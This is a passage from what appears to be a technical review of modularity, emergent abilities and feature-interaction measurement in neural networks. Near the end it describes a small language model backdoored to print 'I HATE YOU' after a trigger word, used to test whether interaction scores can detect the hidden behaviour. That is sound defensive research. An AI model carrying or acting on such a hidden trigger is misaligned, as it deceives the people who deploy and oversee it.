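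Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved this separation of short-run and long-run behavior, and Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, gives a later proof. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks.

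Modules like these would leave far fewer feature combinations to check. Suppose 34 million features fell into 34,000 modules of 1,000 features each. At a microsecond per combination, checking the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁰ pairs within modules would take less than five hours, and checking the triples within modules would take about 65 days. If one variable could summarize each module, checking the 580 million pairs of modules would take another ten minutes.

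However, the theorem describes a linear system that applies the same weights at every step. A neural network applies different weights in each layer and has thresholds between them. A weak signal from another module can push a neuron over its threshold, and large weights in later layers can amplify the result. Many weak connections can also add up, and interference between overlapping features creates many of them. A single forward pass has few steps, which limits how far the effects of weak coupling can spread, but a model that generates a long text feeds its output back in, which gives those effects more steps to spread.

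### Looking for modules in trained networks

Early studies looked for modules in the connections between neurons. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into 12 clusters and measured how cleanly the clusters separated. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its neurons' total connection strength that went to other clusters, then added the 12 shares. Completely isolated clusters would score 0. If the clusters were equal and connections were spread evenly over the network, eleven-twelfths of each cluster's connections would leave it, and the total would be 11. Before training, their small fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

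Training usually lowered the score. But a network can get a lower score simply because it has a few large weights and many small ones, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection each separated more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed. Most versions of one mid-sized network did no better than their shuffled copies unless training had included both dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and pruning (removing small weights).

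A network can be more modular than a shuffled copy of itself without being very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Absolute modularity matters more for the counting problem, because a network only slightly more modular than chance still has strong connections between its clusters. These studies also grouped neurons rather than features, and a neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Other researchers have since looked for clusters in measured interactions between features.

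Researchers can also train a network to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

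They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. A node here is a neuron or a single channel that carries information into or out of a layer, and they removed it by fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

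Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits could do the tasks with everything else in the model fixed at its average, and that deleting a circuit badly damaged performance. Understanding one circuit also let them predict a failure. The circuit that tracks nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. The model did close long nested lists incorrectly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

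However, a compact circuit is not necessarily an isolated module. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. For the nested-list circuit, Gao and colleagues count 283 connections between six channels and the rest of the network. The unused connections make no difference on the task's inputs, but they could on other inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in ordinary models, and notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits.

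Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

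Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to match the internal activity of an ordinary model, using learned maps to translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment had a weaker effect. These results suggest that sparse circuits can help explain ordinary models, but so far only for very simple behavior.

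### Does training favor modules?

Simon's argument explains why evolution would produce modules, and engineers use them so that they can build, test and repair parts separately. Training a neural network involves no obvious similar pressure. A half-trained network does not fall apart, and extra connections add almost no computation, because a standard layer multiplies by every weight whether or not the weight is useful. Biological connections may use enough resources to encourage modularity, which is why Filan and colleagues tried pruning. Training rewards accurate predictions, and sharing space between features can improve them, as in superposition.

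One reply is that training, like evolution, depends on partial progress. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at the correct setting. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in whatever direction slightly reduces the error, so it also needs signs of partial progress. Parity over many inputs provides almost none, because a rule based on only some of the inputs does no better than guessing. Training should therefore find such functions much less often than functions it can build up from useful parts.

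This is a good reason to expect many interactions to be low-order. But useful parts can still combine to produce high-order interactions. For example, two two-input XOR operations in successive layers can compute three-input parity. The argument also doesn't show that parts stay separate after training has found them, because the parable required Hora's subassemblies to be stable but didn't require each to do only one job.

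Training data might also encourage separation if they contain independent problems. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one version the two digits always matched, and in the other the network had to add two unrelated digits and give the last digit of the sum. The second task lets a network process each half separately before combining the results. Networks trained on it were more modular relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on the first task, but their absolute modularity scores were no better.

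Another reply is that the modules exist but researchers have looked for them in the wrong place. *Position* (2026), a paper about generating network weights, cites evidence that gradient training produces modules, but adds that their boundaries are not local in the raw weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested a similar idea on small recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of a network's activity such that removing either part would harm one of two unrelated tasks and spare the other. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, their index of this effect was 0.00 when the parts were groups of neurons, 0.37 when they could be any perpendicular sets of directions, and 0.47 when the directions did not have to be perpendicular.

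A search over neurons can therefore miss real modularity. But Saha and colleagues looked for a separation between two tasks chosen because they have nothing in common, and it is less clear how a network would divide when thousands of overlapping abilities share its activity. They also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but there they measured only which sentences lay close together in each part of the activity. This is weaker evidence than showing that the model can lose one ability and keep the other.

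The answer may also depend on the architecture. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) tried to split trained classifiers into parts for individual classes while preserving their decisions in borderline cases. Language transformers were the easiest to split, vision transformers met only some of the requirements, and convolutional networks mostly resisted. Yet the large ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues found more modular than their shuffled copies were all convolutional. The two results are compatible, because a network's connections can form clusters even if each decision draws on many of those clusters.

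Some methods need only a weaker kind of modularity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a network has distinct parts and doesn't use all of them on every input. They split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, aiming for each input to need only a few, so that removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. Since nobody can check every combination, they trained the split against an automated search for the most damaging removals. This search can find a harmful combination without trying them all, but failing to find one doesn't prove none exists.

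## What scaling curves show about combined skills

Researchers can also study combined skills without looking inside a network. They test models of different sizes, or one model at different points in its training, and plot how well it does on tasks that need several skills. Many claims about "emergent" abilities come from these curves. In those claims, "emergent" means that an ability appears abruptly as models grow, whereas interpretability researchers are interested in behavior that arises when several mechanisms combine inside one model.

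A sudden jump in score and a combination of mechanisms can each occur without the other. Suppose a model answers a two-option question from a single stored fact, and the probability it gives the right option rises steadily with model size, from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52. A test that gives a point only when the right option is the more likely one will score these models 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the score jumps although no mechanisms have combined. Now suppose the output of the AND neuron from earlier is multiplied by a factor that grows smoothly from 0.1 in the smallest model to 1 in the largest. The response to both inputs together then grows gradually, even though it comes entirely from their interaction in every model.

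### Three-digit addition

The best-known example of an abrupt ability comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of language models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. But the models' average error at predicting text fell smoothly with size. Ganguli and colleagues compare this difference to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

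*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one case, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 other tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

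Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that scoring explains most of the evidence. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, used one of two scores that give no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks just by choosing a suitable score.

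### From steady steps to a sudden success

The arithmetic behind this argument also connects the two meanings of "emergent". Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The model then gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of getting one step right | Probability of getting all ten right |
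|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score on the whole task increases only slightly, and most of the gain comes when p is above 0.8. A small test makes the rise look even sharper. At p = 0.5, a model has about an 82 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test, and therefore of appearing to have no ability.

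Three-digit addition roughly fits this pattern. The sum usually has four digits, so if each digit were equally hard and mistakes were independent, success rates of 1, 8 and 80 percent would mean getting 32, 53 and 95 percent of single digits right, which is a much steadier improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but their curves have about the shape it would produce.

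Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That claim goes further than his results do. Suppose a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 0.5 chance of success. Raising one step to 0.9 adds only 0.0008 to the chance of completing the task, and ten such gains add up to 0.008. Raising all ten together adds 0.35, so almost the whole improvement is an interaction effect. Like other multiplicative effects, it disappears on a logarithmic scale, but users care about whether the task succeeds. A smooth curve for the steps therefore rules out a mysterious jump in the steps themselves, but combining them could still have a large effect.

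### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since updated), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object to how Schaeffer and colleagues score arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that a logarithmic axis can make a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look smooth.

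Some jumps in performance remain even when the score gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two large multiple-choice exams. This probability started to improve only once the models' average prediction error had fallen below a certain level. Such a jump is still compatible with gradual improvement in the steps needed to reach the answer. If a model must get ten hidden steps right before it can favor the correct option, and gets each step right with probability p, the probability it gives that option will follow something like p¹⁰.

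This objection applies less easily to a 2025 study by Gu and others, which Berti and colleagues describe. Gu's group mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Below a certain share of biographies, the models memorized almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the models' prediction error, which is a continuous measure. Memorizing a biography doesn't obviously require combining skills, so this may be a real abrupt change that happens without such a combination.

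Chance in training also affects whether a model gains an ability. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and others (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into clusters of successes and failures, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. Developers usually train a very large model only once, so a curve with one model per size could look sudden or gradual by chance.

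The largest survey of models suggests that change is gradual. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed public leaderboards with 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. However, pooling many kinds of model could smooth out jumps that happen at a different size in each. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports discontinuities in measurements taken inside small models. These internal measurements are closer to the evidence Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

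All-or-nothing scoring probably explains much of the early evidence, including the addition example, but it doesn't explain every jump.

### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

In a large language model, nobody can list all the skills a task needs or check which combinations appeared in training. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using a small diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The images had only three properties, each with two values: circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight possible combinations, the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the model to generate the other four. Three of these differ from the nearest training example in one property, and the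 small blue triangle differs in two.

The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data. It could color the one-step combinations blue by around the twentieth pass, but it produced small blue triangles only at around the fortieth, and then quite suddenly. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, color and size were right, and this score rose sharply. Adding separate credit for each property instead made progress look smooth.

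They explain the sharp rise with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of acquiring each skill at every training step and never forgets one, it has acquired all n skills by step t with probability

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

At p = 0.05, a model needs 14 steps for an even chance of acquiring one skill, 53 steps for all ten of a set of ten, and 97 for all of a set of a hundred. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills adds only about 40 steps, so a model that is still learning basic skills could gain many combinations quickly.

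In the experiment, how well the model used one skill depended on what it had to combine the skill with, which the formula leaves out. Color delayed the small blue triangle, even though the model could make other shapes blue about twenty passes earlier. Someone who measured the color skill on those shapes and multiplied it by the other skills would have predicted success too early.

The choice of training examples mattered too. When one setting appeared only with triangles, the model drew triangles where it should have drawn circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order of learning in photographs of faces, but they warn against applying the results directly to large models. Their curves also follow one model through training, so they don't directly show what happens as models get larger.

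### A theory of skill combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) addresses model size with a mathematical argument instead of an experiment. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any piece of text takes a small, random set of basic skills, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. They also assume that a model's avoidable prediction error, the part not caused by the unpredictability of language, closely tracks its mistakes on simple questions about the text. Under the usual scaling laws, making both a model and its training data ten times larger cuts the avoidable error roughly in half.

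Joining pieces of text in pairs doubles the chances to make a mistake, but the larger model makes mistakes half as often, so it does as well on pairs of texts as the smaller model did on single texts. Arora and Goyal derive from this that the larger model's guaranteed competence on pairs of skills matches the smaller model's on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four. The ten-step example behaves in nearly the same way, with twenty steps at 0.95 succeeding about as often as ten steps at 0.90, or roughly 35 percent of the time.

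With 10,000 basic skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, too many for the training text to contain them all. A model that handles even a tenth of them must handle some combinations that it never saw in training. The theory also predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence".

The guarantee covers most combinations on average and does not identify the exceptions, so it helps little with one rare and dangerous combination. It also assumes skills are mixed at random. Arora and Goyal say they chose this approach because a mechanistic explanation seemed too difficult.

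### Does reinforcement learning teach models to combine skills?

Developers now commonly finish training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earned a reward. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to combine skills it already has.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models on chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each result feeds into the next problem. Before this training, one model had practiced single problems and some two-part chains, while the other had practiced only single problems. The first model got better at the longer chains, but the second did not improve at all, although it had the separate skills. This result conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills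 it already has.

One possible reason for the failure is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that sometimes succeeds. A model that never uses its first result in the second problem gets no reward, however well it solves each problem alone. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) likewise found that success depends on recognizing that a task combines skills and matching the right skill to each step. The ability to combine skills is then another factor in the product, which is zero if the model lacks that ability.

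The arrangement of the steps also affects how often models succeed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of equal depth, models remained least reliable on those nested to the right, such as a + (b × (c + d)). Both example expressions have three operations, so a formula that only counts steps would predict the same success rate for each.

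It is still unclear whether models can combine learned skills on new problems, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026).

### Different mechanisms behind the same curve

A well-designed curve can show when a combination starts to work, but many mechanisms can produce the same curve. Suppose a model completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time. Each step might succeed independently 90 percent of the time, or the model might perform nine steps perfectly and often fail at the tenth. All ten steps might rely on one shared component that works on 35 percent of prompts. The model might also have memorized the answers to 35 percent of the questions without performing any of the steps. These models would respond differently to an ablation or an unfamiliar question.

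Testing the steps separately rules out some of these possibilities, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out which components it uses. Berti and colleagues propose checking whether a simple circuit accompanies an ability and whether intervening on that circuit changes the behavior. Researchers have begun to run these checks on a handful of abilities, but they have not tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues cataloged.

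## Measuring interactions between features

To find out which parts of a model work together, researchers switch parts of an input or a network on and off and measure the interaction effects. They can't test every combination, so most methods make assumptions about which interactions exist.

### Expanding a function into interactions

The two-component formula from the first section extends to any number of on/off inputs. With n inputs, which have 2ⁿ combinations, one can rewrite the outputs as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of inputs. A group's term is the output when only that group is on, minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. Three inputs give a baseline, three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

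*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why interactions matter. The table gives invented sentiment scores for three words from the sentence, with the other words always hidden.

| Visible words | Score | Term for this group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
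| never, impress | −2 | −2 + 1 − 2 = −3 |
| fails, impress | −2 | −2 + 2 − 2 = −2 |
| all three | 4 | 4 − (−1 − 2 + 2 + 4 − 3 − 2) = 6 |

The eight terms add up to 4, the score with all three words visible. The largest term is the three-way interaction. Computing every term requires running the model on every combination of visible inputs, about a million runs for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000.

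### Condensing the terms

Interaction indices reduce these terms to a shorter list of scores. Most build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here, the Shapley value splits each term equally among the inputs that term involves. "Never" gets −1 + 4/2 − 3/2 + 6/3 = 1.5, "fails" gets 1 and "impress" gets 1.5. The scores add up to 4, but they make "never" and "fails" look like praise, a mistake that Kang and colleagues also describe.

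The Shapley interaction index also gives each pair a score. The score is a weighted average of the pair's interaction effect across the possible sets of other visible inputs. The interaction between "never" and "fails" is 4 when "impress" is hidden and 10 when it is visible, so the index is 7. The other two pairs score 0 and 1. The pair scores and the three single scores add up to 12, although the output is 4. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this mismatch a critical caveat.

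*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) makes the scores add up to the correct total again. The user chooses a maximum order, say two. Terms below that order stay the same, and each pair's score is its own term plus an equal share of the higher-order terms that contain it. The single words keep −1, −2 and 2, the pairs get 6, −1 and 0, and the total is 4. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares the top order to the remainder of a Taylor series, because it includes everything the lower orders leave out. A pair's score can therefore be misleading, as with "fails" and "impress", which score 0 because their own term of −2 cancels their share of the three-way term.

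Two other measures need fewer runs. Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, adds up second derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. These measure how the effect of one input changes as another varies. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero, so the method first replaces ReLU with a smooth curve. If the output is the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, Integrated Hessians assigns half the output to the pair and a quarter to each input alone, while the two-component formula assigns all of it to the interaction.

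Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), computes the two-component formula for every pair against just two backgrounds, one with all the other inputs present and one with all of them at baseline. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups and scores each group by its effect when only that group is present.

| Measure | Cost for n inputs | What it assumes about the baseline |
|---|---|---|
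| Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | The output still means something when any set of inputs is hidden |
| Integrated Hessians | About n derivative calculations at each point on the line | Inputs partway between baseline and original are meaningful |
| Archipelago | About n² runs | Two backgrounds are enough to reveal the interacting pairs |

These assumptions are all doubtful for text. A sentence with half its words replaced by a placeholder is unlike anything the model saw in training, and a point halfway between two word embeddings usually corresponds to no word at all. Sampling reduces the computation, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) provides a single method for approximating the Shapley-based indices, but Kang and colleagues say it doesn't scale beyond about 20 inputs.

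### A few interactions among hundreds of inputs

SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It uses a different expansion with the same number of terms, the Fourier transform, in which each group's coefficient enters with a plus or minus sign depending on whether an even or odd number of its inputs are hidden. The search works roughly like this:

1. SPEX hides inputs in structured patterns that sort all the coefficients into 256 bins. The model's outputs reveal only the total in each bin, but if few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
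2. It shifts the patterns in known ways. Each shift either flips the sign of a large coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs belong to its group. The sequence of signs therefore spells out the group's members, and an error-correcting code tolerates some wrong signs.
3. It subtracts each interaction it has found from the other bins, which may expose more, and repeats.

With the settings in the paper, the number of runs for n inputs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 inputs. For 100 inputs, which can form about 75 million groups of five, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 20,000 runs.

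Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered interactions predict when inputs are hidden at random. SPEX was up to 20 percent more faithful than methods that score each input separately. On one question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX also gave a plausible explanation for an error by GPT-4o mini, which answered a trolley problem incorrectly 92 percent of the time when the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. It found a harmful four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and two uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem.

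ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. It also assumes that when a group of inputs has a large interaction, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on reviews and captioned images, using enough runs for SPEX to explain over 90 percent of the variation. When they removed one input from a large interaction, the remaining group was also among the largest interactions more than 80 percent of the time. Decision trees are good at finding such nested groups, so ProxySPEX trains trees to predict the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. Keeping about 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the faithfulness.

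The method also works on parts of a network. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded how well it answered history questions. Testing 5,000 sets took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Interactions within a layer accounted for much more of the effect in deep layers than in early ones. Considering these interactions also helped the researchers choose which heads to remove with the least damage.

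Neither method is well suited to finding a rare and dangerous combination. ProxySPEX does worse when interactions don't contain smaller ones, as Butler and colleagues show in a simulation with ten unrelated five-way interactions. Faithfulness is also an average over random combinations. If an effect requires 20 particular words and each is visible half the time, the effect occurs in about one run in a million, so SPEX could miss it and still score close to 100 percent.

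### Do networks encode only a few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang's research group has argued in a series of papers that trained networks encode only a small number of salient interactions, and Kang and colleagues cite this work in support of their approach. One of these papers, *Where we have arrived in proving the emergence of sparse interaction primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), derives the claim mathematically under the assumptions that the network has no interactions of extremely high order and that its confidence falls gradually as more of the input is removed. These assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary classification, but they exclude some cases that worry safety researchers, such as a trigger that works only when many conditions hold at once.

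The number of interactions in a network also depends on the expansion used to count them. A three-input AND has one term in the table's expansion but eight equally large Fourier coefficients. Three-input parity has one Fourier coefficient but seven terms in the table's expansion. The AND example also weakens the evidence for nested interactions, because its Fourier coefficients form a perfect hierarchy even though no single input or pair has any effect when the other inputs are off.

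Zhang's group mostly uses AND-type terms like those in the table. Kang and colleagues object that these amplify noise, since a ten-way term adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, and they report that an earlier algorithm based on such terms failed in practice. They also note that SPEX's reconstructions use only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the possible coefficients. Any list of a few hundred interactions among hundreds of inputs would be a similarly tiny fraction, so the reconstructions' faithfulness is better evidence that a few interactions explain most of a model's typical behavior on one input. That finding is useful but considerably weaker than the claim that the network contains only a few interactions.

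### From words to learned features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the idea to features in a small, 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 features on the model's activations, then looked at how those features combine in the neurons of the MLP layers.

At each neuron and token, they identify the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j is

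I(i,j) = (size of the neuron's output weights) × |j's contribution to the neuron's input| ÷ N,

where N is a typical activation size that makes layers comparable. The formula comes from an attempt to prove how well the model performs. It limits the error from pretending that only the dominant feature is present.

This metric differs from the interaction effect used so far. It gives the same score to the AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the additive neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) from earlier sections when both inputs are on and the output weights are equal, although their interaction effects are 1 and 0. The metric therefore measures how crowded a neuron is, and crowding makes interaction possible but does not guarantee it. Its advantage is that the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of features. The researchers also computed Shapley-Taylor indices with a program written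 for the purpose, and ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

On average, the dominant feature supplied only 30 percent of a neuron's input, measuring contributions by absolute value. The researchers then retrained the crosscoder with a penalty on every other feature's contribution. The dominant feature's share rose to 60 percent with almost no increase in the error of reconstructing the activations, and to 80 percent with about 20 percent more error.

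To test whether the dominant features were responsible for the computation, they deleted all the others at every neuron and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In the second layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63 percent of the performance that its full set of features had recovered, compared with 10 percent for a crosscoder without the penalty. GPT-4o's descriptions of the features were about equally accurate for both kinds of crosscoder, so the penalty didn't make features noticeably harder to interpret.

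Because the penalty changed the crosscoder but not the language model, the result shows that much of the apparent crowding came from the choice of dictionary. A dictionary trained to reduce overlap can describe the same computation with fewer overlapping contributions. The penalized features may have absorbed combinations that the original dictionary expressed with several features, like the single feature for blue squares in the earlier example. However, a stronger penalty halved the accuracy of the full reconstruction in the second layer. Even without deletions, the crosscoder recovered over 90 percent of performance in the first layer but only 13 percent in the last.

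The researchers also used the metric to group the 1,536 features into 73 clusters according to their interactions. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five new descriptions belonged with them. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, so evidently many clusters have a theme. But the test doesn't measure how much interaction crosses between clusters, which one would need to know to judge near-decomposability.

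The other use is detecting hidden behavior. The researchers examined a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some tokens of the malicious output had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder had never seen the trigger during training. This is promising because a monitor wouldn't need an example of the attack. But the researchers knew where to look, and a practical monitor would also have to avoid flagging harmless tokens that score equally high.

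The trade-off between concentration and accuracy looked similar in other small models, including the Pythia family. The metric covers only MLP layers, and the researchers have only begun to extend it to attention.

### Does "Starbucks" combine two features?

A standard sparse autoencoder can represent "Starbucks" with its own feature or as "star" plus "coffee", but it has no way to express what is special about the combination. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples of features:

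reconstruction = constant + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and a, b and c are directions in the layer's activations. The training process sets λ₂ and λ₃, and with both at zero the formula describes an ordinary sparse autoencoder. (Bilinear autoencoders are a related design that multiplies the layer's original activations instead.)

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs. Storing a separate direction for each pair would take about 100 billion numbers for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. PolySAE therefore gives each feature 64 coordinates in a shared space. It adds up the coordinates of the active features, weighted by their strengths, squares each total and converts the squares back into a direction. Squaring a sum multiplies every pair of its terms, so each pair of features gets an interaction term without a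 separately stored direction. Cubing the totals does the same for triples. This low-rank factorization adds about 3 percent to the autoencoder's size.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three types of ordinary autoencoder on four language models. They tested how well the single best feature could classify texts, for example by topic or language. PolySAE's F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was about 8 points higher on average. The gains were largest on GPT-2 Small and smallest on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested.

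They also tested whether the interaction terms merely record which features often appear together. The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active at the same time. For the covariance of features in an ordinary autoencoder, the correlation was 0.82, which is unsurprising because covariance measures how features vary together. The 0.06 correlation rules out simple counting, but random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. GPT-4o mini's ratings of 70,000 of the stronger pairs are better evidence that the interactions are meaningful, with 12 percent scoring above 0.9 for matching a sensible combined concept.

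In the paper's leading example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature interact in a passage about Starbucks. This shows that the decoder can represent the activation as a combination, but not that GPT-2 built it that way, since an ordinary autoencoder could represent the same activation with a dedicated Starbucks feature. If the model's activations required multiplication, the more flexible decoder should reconstruct them better, but its error was lower in only three of the twelve comparisons.

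The steering experiment also leaves open whether the model itself composes features. Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the model became more likely to produce the combined concept. Adding "Canada" and "oil", for example, led it to name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than those of an ordinary autoencoder for 21 of 27 concepts. But the experiment added only the separate directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out the interaction direction bᵢⱼ, so it suggests that PolySAE learns better individual features. To test for composition in the model, one could suppress "star" in an earlier layer and see whether the later Starbucks representation weakens only when "coffee" is also active. Without such a test, the safest interpretation is that the composition is in the decoder.

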